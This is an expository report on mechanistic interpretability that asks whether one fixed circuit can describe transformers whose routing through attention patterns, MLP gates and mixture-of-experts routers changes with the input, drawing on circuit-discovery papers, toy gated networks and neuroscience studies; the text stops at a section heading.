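# Can one static circuit describe a model whose wiring depends on context?

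## What does it mean for a network's wiring to depend on its input?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a neural network compute its output. Much of the work is a search for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections that researchers think produce some behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to end a sentence. The word suggests an electronic circuit, where the wiring stays the same whatever current runs through it.

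Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that govern how its parts affect one another, and the weights then stay the same for every prompt. But some parts of the model act as gates, whose values depend on the input and determine how much of another signal passes through. Information from two prompts can therefore take different paths through the same weights. In this report, "routing" means the set of paths that carry information on a given input. People disagree about whether one fixed circuit can describe a model whose routing changes, partly because they use "circuit" and "same" in different senses.

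### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but lets any later layer use what an earlier layer added.

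Two kinds of part do the adding. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. MLP blocks (the feed-forward part of each layer) transform the vector at each position separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

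GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that circuit researchers still use as their standard example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Here, "component" means one attention head or one whole MLP block. Because the stream is a sum, the output of any component can reach any later component directly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 of these connections, or edges, in GPT-2 small. Researchers can also divide the model into smaller parts, such as single neurons or features, which are directions or learned units in the network's activity that stand for a recognisable concept.

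### Where the input sets a gate

Attention is the clearest case. Each head has fixed matrices that turn the stream at every position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. Write $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head then adds to position $i$ the quantity

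$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ are fixed after training and determine what the head does with the information it reads. The attention pattern $A$ determines which positions the head reads from, and the model computes it anew for every prompt.

A thought experiment from Elhage et al. gives "input-dependent wiring" an exact meaning. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the wiring is static. A different prompt produces different attention patterns and therefore a different linear function.

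MLP blocks contain gates too. The classic block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is an activation function. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, a common choice, a neuron passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero, contributing nothing at that token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note two newer designs in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Llama 3 uses a variant called SwiGLU, which makes the gate explicit by multiplying one transformed copy of the input by another. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of many parallel MLP blocks for each token and the rest do not run.

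Normalisation is a milder gate. Before a component reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. For a fixed input, this is little more than multiplying by a single number. The number varies with the input, but it scales every contribution equally, so it does not favour one path over another. Researchers mostly fold it into the neighbouring weights.

### Mary, John and the name movers

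The running example in this literature is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

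In the last step, the name-mover heads copy a name to the end of the sentence. When Wang and his co-authors simulated these heads attending perfectly to a given name, that name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the fixed weights of a name mover would output "John" as readily as "Mary", and the attention pattern determines which name it copies.

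Other heads, which make up a large part of the IOI circuit, set that pattern. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and record that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry this record to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name movers and lowers their attention to John. When the researchers replaced this record with one from a sentence with three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to John and less to Mary.

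### Three things called "the circuit"

Sometimes "the circuit" means the full graph of parameters, which includes every component and every possible connection. This graph is by definition the same for all inputs.

A per-prompt circuit contains only the parts and connections that mattered for one input. One kind is the attribution graph, whose edges show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

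A task circuit, such as the 26 heads for IOI, is a summary over many prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual method, which scores every edge on every example, averages the scores, and keeps the top-ranked edges. They object that averaging treats all the examples as instances of one computation, and that the method couldn't return two circuits even if the model used two. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead extract a circuit for each input and keep the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits.

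The full graph cannot vary with the input, and neither can a task circuit, because whoever built it combined results from many prompts. A researcher can therefore detect a change in routing only by comparing per-prompt circuits, or task circuits built from different sets of prompts.

### Three claims of sameness

The claim that two per-prompt circuits are the same can mean three things. The weakest version is that both circuits contain the same components. A stronger version is that the same connections link those components. The strongest is that the same signals pass along those connections.

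These come apart in practice. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time, following back the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. They compared sentences that begin "Mary and John" with sentences that begin "John and Mary", John being the giver in both. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, did its job in both. But the signals arriving at it had a negative cosine similarity, which means that they pointed in partly opposite directions. When Mary came second, earlier heads had marked her as something like the second item in a pair. When she came first that mark was no use, and the model relied on looser cues about parallel structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so the wording is suggestive at best. The difference in direction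 does not depend on it.)

The same team tested a multilingual model, mGPT, on IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They found that the languages shared components, but many of the signals were specific to one language. A researcher who compared only the components would have reported one circuit for all four languages.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

The basic experiment, activation patching, needs two prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one that changes the answer. For IOI, Hanna and his co-authors change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then runs the clean one again, replacing the activity on one edge with its value from the corrupted run. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrinks, the edge mattered to the answer.

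Doing this for 32,491 edges takes a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ (here, minus the logit gap) is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. Two forward passes and one backward pass suffice for the whole graph.

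The trouble is that a slope at one point can mislead, and gates are a good place for this to happen. A ReLU neuron that is off on the clean prompt has a slope of exactly zero, even if the corrupted prompt would switch it on. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, therefore averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

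with $z$ and $z'$ the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Five blends were enough. The gain can be large: on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), the plain EAP circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, found a version of EAP-IG the best on average across their tasks and models. It remains an approximation. In Hanna's IOI test on GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, when scored by the logit gap, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

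That scale is faithfulness, which is measured using ablation. Ablating a part means removing its contribution by setting its activity to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. The choice affects the result. Wang and his co-authors found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a part's usual level of activity. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which remove the information about who is who but keep the grammar.

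A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the form that Mueller and his co-authors use,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit gap, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with all its components ablated. Say the full model has a gap of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then $f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8$. The score can go above 1, since a circuit may leave out heads that push against the right answer (the IOI circuit has some of these), and it can fall below 0. Also, $m$ is normally an average over a dataset, so a high score is compatible with failure on a minority of prompts.

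Ablation can also alter the routing it is meant to measure, because it changes what later components receive, which can reset their gates. When Wang's team removed all the name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do not move the name began to do so.

For comparing two circuits directly, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

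$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share half their edges score only 50/150, or about 0.33. Researchers can compute the index over components, over edges, or, as Franco and colleagues do, over edges together with the signals they carry, so it can be used to assess any of the claims of sameness above.

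The overlap between two circuits doesn't show whether one can perform the other's task. Hanna's team compared a circuit for naming the country of a given capital with one for naming the category of a given thing (for example, that diamonds are gems). The circuits' components had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

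### The question, stated more carefully

The answer to the title question is trivially yes in one sense, because the whole model, gates included, is a single static description that is correct on every input. But that description is far too big to be an explanation. The dispute is over whether a much smaller description, chosen once, stays correct as the inputs vary.

A small fixed circuit might not describe the model across all prompts, even if every single prompt had a small circuit. For example, each prompt could use 2% of the edges, but not the same 2%. A fixed circuit that is right for all the prompts must contain every edge that any of them needs, so with enough variety it approaches the full graph. If the prompts share most of their edges, the fixed circuit stays small. There are also intermediate cases, and Li and Subramani end by asking whether a circuit should be a "fuzzy" subgraph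 that varies across inputs.

Two papers from June 2026 support different readings of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task trigger different circuits. It concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence, using tokens that ranged from rare to common in the training data. These circuits also differed in their edges, but edges found for one frequency range mostly worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

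These results do not strictly conflict, because one came from varying the wording and the other from varying the frequency of the tokens. But they do show that a difference between two measured circuits is, by itself, weak evidence that the model is doing something different. Brain imaging researchers have had a similar argument over whether the measured connections between brain regions really change from moment to moment or only appear to.

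## Can fixed weights and changing gates be written as one graph?

Fixed weights and changing gates can be written as one graph if the graph includes the gates. Interpretability researchers usually draw graphs with a single fixed number on each edge, so an edge cannot switch off when the context changes. A network with three inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the problem.

### Two paths and a switch

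Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 10, let the context $c$ be 0 or 1, and define

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 10c - 10), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 10c), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

When $c = 1$, the tens in the first unit cancel and $h_1 = x_1$. The second unit receives $x_2 - 10$, which is never positive, so it outputs zero. When $c = 0$, the first unit outputs zero and $h_2 = x_2$. The network therefore outputs $x_1$ when $c = 1$ and $x_2$ when $c = 0$, with the same weights. For $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 2$, the output is 8 when $c = 1$ and 2 when $c = 0$.

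In either context alone, a linear graph with one edge of weight 1 describes the network exactly. The edge runs from $x_1$ to $y$ in the first context and from $x_2$ to $y$ in the second. Merging the two graphs gives wrong predictions. Averaging them gives each edge a weight of ½ and predicts 5 in both contexts, while keeping both edges at full weight predicts 10 in both. Adding a linear edge from $c$ with a weight of 6 to the second merged graph would reproduce the difference between the correct outputs, 2 and 8. The same edge would fail for input pairs with a different gap, because switching $c$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $x_1 - x_2$.

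Keeping both paths together with their gates is exact:

$$y = g_1\,(x_1 + 10c - 10) + g_2\,(x_2 - 10c),$$

where each gate $g$ is 1 if the bracket it multiplies is positive and 0 otherwise. This is one static graph. Nothing in it changes between contexts except the values that it computes.

A task circuit tested by ablation is this kind of gated graph, because its units still open and close depending on their inputs. A pooled circuit that contains both paths would fit both contexts perfectly, even though no single input uses both.

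The graph would also have to contain the edges from $c$. If we keep both paths but ablate the context edges by fixing $c$ at its average of 0.5, then $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(8 + 5 - 10) = 3$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the output is 3 in every context.

| Description, for $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 2$ | Output when $c = 1$ | Output when $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 8 | 2 |
| Linear graph for $c = 1$, used in both contexts | 8 | 8 |
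| Average of the two linear graphs | 5 | 5 |
| Both edges, no gates | 10 | 10 |
| Both paths with gates, context edges ablated | 3 | 3 |
| Both paths with gates and context edges | 8 | 2 |

### The same thing for any ReLU network

The trick of writing a ReLU as a gate times its input works at any size. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, apply it to every unit of a fully connected network and multiply out. A path starts at one input, goes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. The output of the whole network is then a sum over paths,

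$$\hat y(x) = \sum_p x_p\, A(x,p)\, v(p),$$

where $x_p$ is the input at which path $p$ starts, $v(p)$ is the product of the weights along it, and $A(x,p)$ is the product of its gates. One closed gate is enough to make $A(x,p)$ zero. All the $v(p)$ are fixed after training, and everything that depends on context is in $A$. (Biases fit the same scheme if we treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1.)

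A network usually has far more paths than weights. With $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, $d-1$ hidden layers of $w$ units each, and one output, there are $d_{\text{in}}\,w^{d-1}$ paths. For example, a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel in a standard image of a handwritten digit, and two hidden layers of 100 units has 88,500 weights but 7.84 million paths. Writing out a circuit path by path is therefore impractical. The sum over paths is useful mainly because it separates the part of the computation that stays the same from the part that varies.

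It also gives a natural measure of how much routing two inputs share: the number of paths open on both. In a fully connected network this number is a product over layers, so the shared fraction shrinks quickly with depth. If two inputs share 90% of their active units in each of ten hidden layers, they share only about 35% of their active paths ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). A researcher who counts units and one who counts paths could therefore disagree about whether the routing changed between the same two inputs.

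An experiment by Lakshminarayanan and Singh bears on how much a graph would lose by leaving out the gates. They used two networks of the same shape, one to supply the gates and the other to supply the weights. When they froze gates taken from a network late in its training and trained only the second network's weights, starting from random values, it classified new images about as well as an ordinary ReLU network. Gates from early in training gave worse results. They conclude that almost all of what such a network learns is stored in its gates. The experiments used small image datasets, so "almost all" may not hold for a language model, but the result suggests that a description with the weights and no gates could miss much of what the model learned.

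### One linear graph per region

One could drop the gates and draw a separate linear graph for each pattern of open and closed units. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls the set of inputs that produce a given pattern an activation region. Each region is convex, and the network is exactly linear inside it. The two-path network has two regions that matter, one for each context.

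For larger networks, the cost of this approach depends on how many regions there are, and the worst case is very bad. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a lower bound on the largest possible number for a fully connected network with $n_0$ inputs. Each hidden layer except the last contributes a factor equal to its width divided by $n_0$, rounded down, and the last layer contributes the number of regions it could create on its own. With two inputs and five layers of 20 units, the bound is $10^4 \times 211$, so some choice of weights produces at least 2.1 million regions. But this requires weights that make units turn on and off again and again across the input space, and neither random initialisation nor training seems to find them. Hanin and Rolnick showed that the average number is bounded by roughly

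$$\frac{(\text{number of units})^{n_0}}{n_0!},$$

regardless of depth. For the same network that is about 5,000. They also counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space while networks trained on handwritten digits. The count started near the predicted value and changed little.

The number of regions is manageable only when the input has few dimensions, because the number of dimensions is in the exponent. An MLP block the size of those in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 units. If it used ReLU, the standard count for a single hidden layer would give more than $10^{700}$ regions. Real text reaches only a tiny fraction of them, and a researcher needs graphs only for those. Still, two prompts share a region only if each of the 3,072 units is on for both or off for both, which seems unlikely for prompts that differ in any interesting way. Without a way to group similar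 regions, a researcher would need nearly one graph per prompt.

### Why training favours shared paths

Whether regions can be grouped depends on what networks learn. A network could solve ten tasks with ten separate sets of paths, or it could send all ten through shared paths in the middle. A static graph would need to include far fewer paths in the second case.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, found a setting in which they could work out the preference exactly. In a gated deep linear network, the units have no activation function and all the nonlinearity comes from explicit gates. Each node $v$ of the graph is a layer of units, each edge $q$ carries a weight matrix $W_q$, and the activity of a node is

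$$h_v = g_v \sum_{q\,:\,t(q)=v} g_q\, W_q\, h_{s(q)} .$$

Here $s(q)$ and $t(q)$ are the nodes where edge $q$ starts and ends, $g_v$ is a gate on node $v$, and $g_q$ is a gate on edge $q$. The experimenter supplies the gates with each training example, so the network learns only its weights.

Suppose gradient descent trains the network to reduce its squared error, in very small steps. The weights on an edge $e$ then change according to

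$$\tau \frac{dW_e}{dt} = \sum_{p \ni e} W_{\text{after}}^{\top}\Big[\Sigma^{yx}(p) - \sum_j W_j\,\Sigma^{x}(j,p)\Big] W_{\text{before}}^{\top}.$$

The sum runs over all paths $p$ that use the edge, and $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ are the products of the weights before and after the edge on each path. The bracket is the error left for path $p$ to correct. Its first term is the correlation between input and target over the examples on which $p$ is open. Its second term is what all the paths $j$ to the same output already contribute on those examples. The gates affect the equation only through these correlations, so each path is in effect an ordinary linear network trained on its own selection of the data.

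If the correlation matrices share the same singular vectors (the directions along which a matrix only stretches), and the weights start out aligned with them, each weight matrix reduces to a list of singular values $B_e$ that evolve independently:

$$\tau\frac{dB_e}{dt} = \sum_{p \ni e} B_{p\setminus e}\Big[S(p) - \sum_j B_j\,D(j,p)\Big].$$

$B_{p\setminus e}$ is the product of the values along the path, excluding edge $e$, and $S$ and $D$ are the singular values of the two correlations. This is the "race reduction". An edge on many paths has many terms in its sum, so it learns faster.

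The main example is a switchboard with $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output. The network must send any input to any output on request, which makes $M^2$ routes. A dedicated path for each route or one middle layer shared by all of them can bring the training error to zero. If $P$ routes share each middle layer, the equations for how the outer and middle weights change during training begin with the factors $\sqrt{P}/M^2$ and $P/M^2$, respectively. With $M = 10$, going from no sharing ($P = 1$) to complete sharing ($P = 100$) speeds up learning tenfold in the outer layers and a hundredfold in the middle layer, for the same values of the weights. In a network that has both kinds of path, the shared ones correct most of the error before the dedicated ones have learned much.

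Saxe and colleagues tested this on images. They rotated the images to make different kinds of input and permuted the labels to make different kinds of output. Once they had trained about 40% of the routes, the network performed almost perfectly on the untrained ones. This happened only when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the network fitted the trained routes but learned no shared representation and failed on the rest.

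The shared solution is close to ideal for someone who wants a static graph. The middle layer does the same thing on every route, so one ungated description of it is correct everywhere, and the gates matter only at the two ends. The weakness is that the experimenter chose the gates, whereas a real network has to produce them from its own weights. The result shows only which paths dominate once the gates permit sharing.

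Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, close part of that gap. They note that any ReLU network has a gated linear equivalent, which can be made by copying its gates. The copy is useless as an explanation if it has as many gate patterns as the original, so they looked for the equivalent with the fewest. In their task, the network receives an item and one of three contexts. Some properties of the item are correct in every context and others in only one.

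With three contexts, they found one common pathway and three others, each open in two contexts. No unit belonged to a single context. They tried up to five contexts, and with $C$ contexts, each contextual pathway was open in $C-1$ of them. Each pathway therefore produces some wrong answers, which the others cancel. A network with one pathway per context learns more slowly, and its learning curve did not match that of the ReLU network.

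This makes overlap between circuits harder to interpret. In the three-context network, any two contexts share two of the four pathways, a Jaccard index of 0.5. With five contexts, the index rises to 4/6, or about 0.67, even though the network has more contexts to distinguish. Because the pathways correct one another's errors, describing one of them explains little of what the network does in any context.

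A network also doesn't necessarily learn the simplest routing that works. In a smaller experiment, Jarvis and colleagues used four data points that a single straight boundary could separate by a margin of $2\Delta$. ReLU networks used two pathways when $\Delta$ was above roughly 0.82. Below that, they used four, one for each data point. The four-pathway solution was faster to learn, although a straight boundary could still separate the points.

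These are toy networks, mostly with one hidden layer, and the method reportedly helps only when the number of pathways is small. Nobody has derived the equivalent for a transformer. The toy networks do give a reason to hope that the paths in a trained network overlap heavily, but heavy overlap may not make them easy to interpret.

### Attention has no regions

Transformers add a gate that is neither open nor closed. In the tensor notation of Elhage and colleagues, the attention head of the previous section is

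$$h(x) = \big(A(x) \otimes W_O W_V\big)\, x,$$

a linear map whose coefficients depend on the input through the attention pattern $A$. The first factor mixes the token positions, and the second acts on the vector at each position. The sum over paths carries over as well. For a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, multiplying out the layers gives

$$T(x) = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h(x) \otimes \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big),$$

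with $W_E$ the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the one that turns vectors into logits. The first term is the direct path from each token to the prediction of the next. In each of the other terms the second factor is a fixed table that says how reading one token changes the score of every other, and only $A^h$ depends on the prompt. With more layers, the attention patterns along a path multiply, just as ReLU gates do.

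The router in a mixture of experts fits the same scheme, since it gates a whole MLP block. But an attention weight can take any value between 0 and 1, and it shifts a little with every change in the input, so the linear map doesn't stay constant over any region of inputs. The smooth activation functions in current models, such as the Swish inside SwiGLU, have the same effect. For these networks, each linear graph holds for only a single input.

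Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for full-sized models, including Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Golden ran each model on a prompt, froze the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the gating part of each activation function at the values they took, and computed the remaining linear map, which has one matrix $J_i$ for each token. Multiplying each token's input vector $x_i$ by $J_i$ and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The model's ordinary derivative, computed with nothing frozen, did not reproduce the output.

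The map is exact only for that one prompt and not for even very similar inputs, so every new prompt needs a new computation. The map is also large. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each $J_i$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, so a ten-token prompt needs about 94 million numbers. However, these matrices compress well because a few directions account for most of what each one does. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", those directions translate into words such as "most", "bridge" and "Marin".

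For a ReLU, the function itself determines which part is the gate and which is the signal, but for a product of two signals, the split is partly the analyst's choice. SwiGLU multiplies $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ by $Zx$, where $W$ and $Z$ are learned matrices. Golden freezes the first factor and lets the second vary. Since $\mathrm{Swish}(u)$ is $u$ times a sigmoid, an analyst could instead freeze the sigmoid and $Zx$, and let $Wx$ vary. That also gives a linear map that is exact at the prompt, but with different entries.

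### Colour, motion and a fixed recurrent network

Neuroscientists faced the same choice when they tried to explain how a brain area with stable connections can follow different rules in different contexts. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques to watch a cloud of moving coloured dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, and the correct target for the same dots could change with the cue.

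The standard expectation was that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Recordings from that area showed otherwise. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore moved the neural activity further along the "motion" direction than moderate motion it was supposed to use, and yet had almost no effect on the choice. (The colour signals in one of the two monkeys were ambiguous.)

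To find out how the selection could happen so late, they trained an artificial recurrent network, in which the units feed back into one another, on the same task. It received motion, colour and context as inputs, and its weights stayed fixed after training. In each context, the network had a line of nearly stable states, and its position along that line recorded the evidence so far. Near the line the network behaved almost linearly, so they could describe its behaviour there with two vectors, the direction of the line and what they call the selection vector, $s$. After a brief input pushes the state by $i$ and the network settles, the state has moved along the line by the dot product $s \cdot i$.

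As an example with invented numbers, suppose the state has two coordinates and the first records the choice. In both contexts, a motion pulse pushes the state by $(0.5, 1)$ and a colour pulse pushes it by $(0.5, -1)$. If the selection vector in the motion context is $(1, 0.5)$, the motion pulse ends up moving the choice by $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ and the colour pulse by $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. If the selection vector in the colour context is $(1, -0.5)$, the results swap. In each context, both pulses initially move the choice by 0.5, and feedback in the network then doubles one push and cancels the other.

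Mante and colleagues found that in the trained network, the line pointed in much the same direction in both contexts while the selection vector turned. The context input turns the selection vector in roughly the way that $c$ acts in the two-path network, by moving the units to a different part of their activation functions, where the same weights produce a different linear system. So the recurrent network itself is one gated graph, and there are two linear graphs, each correct in one context.

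Later work has qualified the account, some of it by the same people. Mante and Sussillo are both among the authors of a study of rats by Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. The rats heard a series of clicks and had to judge either where most of them came from or whether most were high or low. For each feature, let $s_1$ and $i_1$ be the selection vector and the input push when the feature is relevant, and $s_2$ and $i_2$ the same when it is not. Then

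$$s_1\cdot i_1 - s_2\cdot i_2 = \bar s\cdot\Delta i + \Delta s\cdot\bar i ,$$

where bars are averages over the two contexts and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. Context can work by changing the input, by changing the selection vector, or by any mixture. In the invented example, a constant selection vector of $(1, 0)$ would do just as well if the motion pulse were $(1, 1)$ in the motion context and $(0, 1)$ in the colour context.

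The original analysis could not have found a change in the input between contexts, because it described the network by the total signal each unit receives, and an outside input adds the same amount to that total in every context. Pagan and colleagues instead described the network by the units' outputs, where the effect of an input also depends on how steep each unit's activation function is at that moment. They then trained 1,000 networks, and most relied mainly on a changing selection vector, as the 2013 paper had reported. But they could also build networks by hand with any mixture of input changes and selection vector changes, and all of these produced average activity that looked like the recordings. Training had found only some of the possible solutions, and their match to the recordings was not evidence that the brain uses those solutions rather than the others.

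The rats also used different solutions. Context can affect the choice signal immediately, by changing the input along the choice direction, or gradually, if the network has to settle first. This timing differed between the seven rats with recordings, and even between the two features in one rat. The differences seem real, because the timing in the neurons predicted how each rat weighted early and late clicks (correlation 0.73, in the direction the theory required).

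*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models directly to the monkey recordings. One model let the internal dynamics change with context while the inputs stayed fixed, and another let the inputs change while the dynamics stayed fixed. They fitted about equally well, and letting both change did not improve the fit. A model in which neither could change fitted much worse. So the wiring inside the area or the signals arriving there must depend on context, but these data cannot determine which.

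Interpretability researchers are better placed, since they can read every weight and intervene on any part of the model. They can usually find out which component sets a gate. But they still have to choose how to describe SwiGLU and the recurrent network. In the recurrent network, two correct linear descriptions of the same fixed weights put the effect of context in different places. Two people who report that "the connections changed" and "only the inputs changed" may therefore be describing the same mechanism.

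### What each kind of graph costs

Suppose a network contains twenty copies of the two-path example, each with its own context switch, and adds up their outputs. An ungated graph needs 40 edges, two for each copy, and is wrong for almost every input. A gated graph needs 120 edges, because each copy has four edges into its hidden units and two out of them, and is right for every input. Separate linear graphs, one for each combination of switch settings, would need only 20 edges each, but we would need $2^{20}$ of them, a little over a million.

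An ungated graph therefore takes little work to build and is adequate as long as the inputs never flip a gate that matters. This can hold for a narrow set of prompts, or for a shared middle layer like the one in the switchboard network.

A gated graph has to include every edge that at least one input needs, plus the parts that set the gates. Those parts can make up most of the graph. In the circuit for "Mary and John", many of the heads only steer the attention of the name movers. The number of other edges grows with the variety of inputs, though slowly if training favours shared paths. A gated graph is also harder to read, since one has to run it to find out what it does on a given input.

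Linear graphs for separate regions are the easiest to read. Two vectors for each context explained more about the recurrent network than its full table of weights did. This approach works well when there are two contexts and the experimenter knows which one applies. In a language model, nobody labels the context, so a collection of linear graphs needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule has to reproduce what the gates do. Attribution graphs, which fix attention patterns at their values for one prompt, don't include this rule.

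## How do mixture-of-experts models route their inputs?

In an ordinary transformer, thousands of gates together determine which linear graph applies to an input. Mixture-of-experts models also have a router, a gate that is much easier to read. It picks the few parallel MLP blocks, or experts, that run on each token. This design is now standard. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the ten top-ranked models with a published architecture all used it. Anyone who can run such a model can record exactly which experts ran on which token, but it is less clear how much that record reveals about the mechanism.

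### Scores, selection and a weighted sum

The router in each layer is a learned matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the vector $h$ at a token position gives one score for each expert, $r = W_r h$. The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If $S$ is that set and $E_j(h)$ is the output of expert $j$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{j \in S} g_j\,E_j(h), \qquad g_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{i \in S} e^{r_i}} .$$

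Suppose there are four experts, $k$ is 2, and the scores are 2, 1, 0.9 and −1. The first two experts run, with weights 0.73 and 0.27. If a small change in context raises the third score to 1.1, expert 3 replaces expert 2, with a weight of 0.29. A change that small would shift an attention weight slightly, but here it replaces one whole MLP block with another.

*OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model with 16 layers of 64 experts each, where every layer runs 8 experts per token. That allows 4,426,165,368 selections in one layer and about $10^{154}$ combinations across all the layers. Many of these combinations differ by only a few experts, so the count is a poor measure of how many distinct computations the model has. The overlap expected by chance is more useful to know. Two random selections of 8 from 64 share one expert on average, or 12.5%.

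Designers add two things to this scheme. One is load balancing, which stops training from sending most tokens to a few experts while the rest sit idle. DeepSeek-V3 does this mainly with a bias $b_i$ for each expert. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule: the layer selects on $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the expert's score, and training updates the bias by

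$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar n - n_i),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received, $\bar n$ is the average and $\eta$ is a small step. The bias affects only which experts run and does not enter their weights in the sum, as *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out.

The other addition is shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's choices. In the first few layers of DeepSeek's newer model, a fixed function of the token's ID picks the experts, so context does not affect the selection (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

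### Token, language, topic and context

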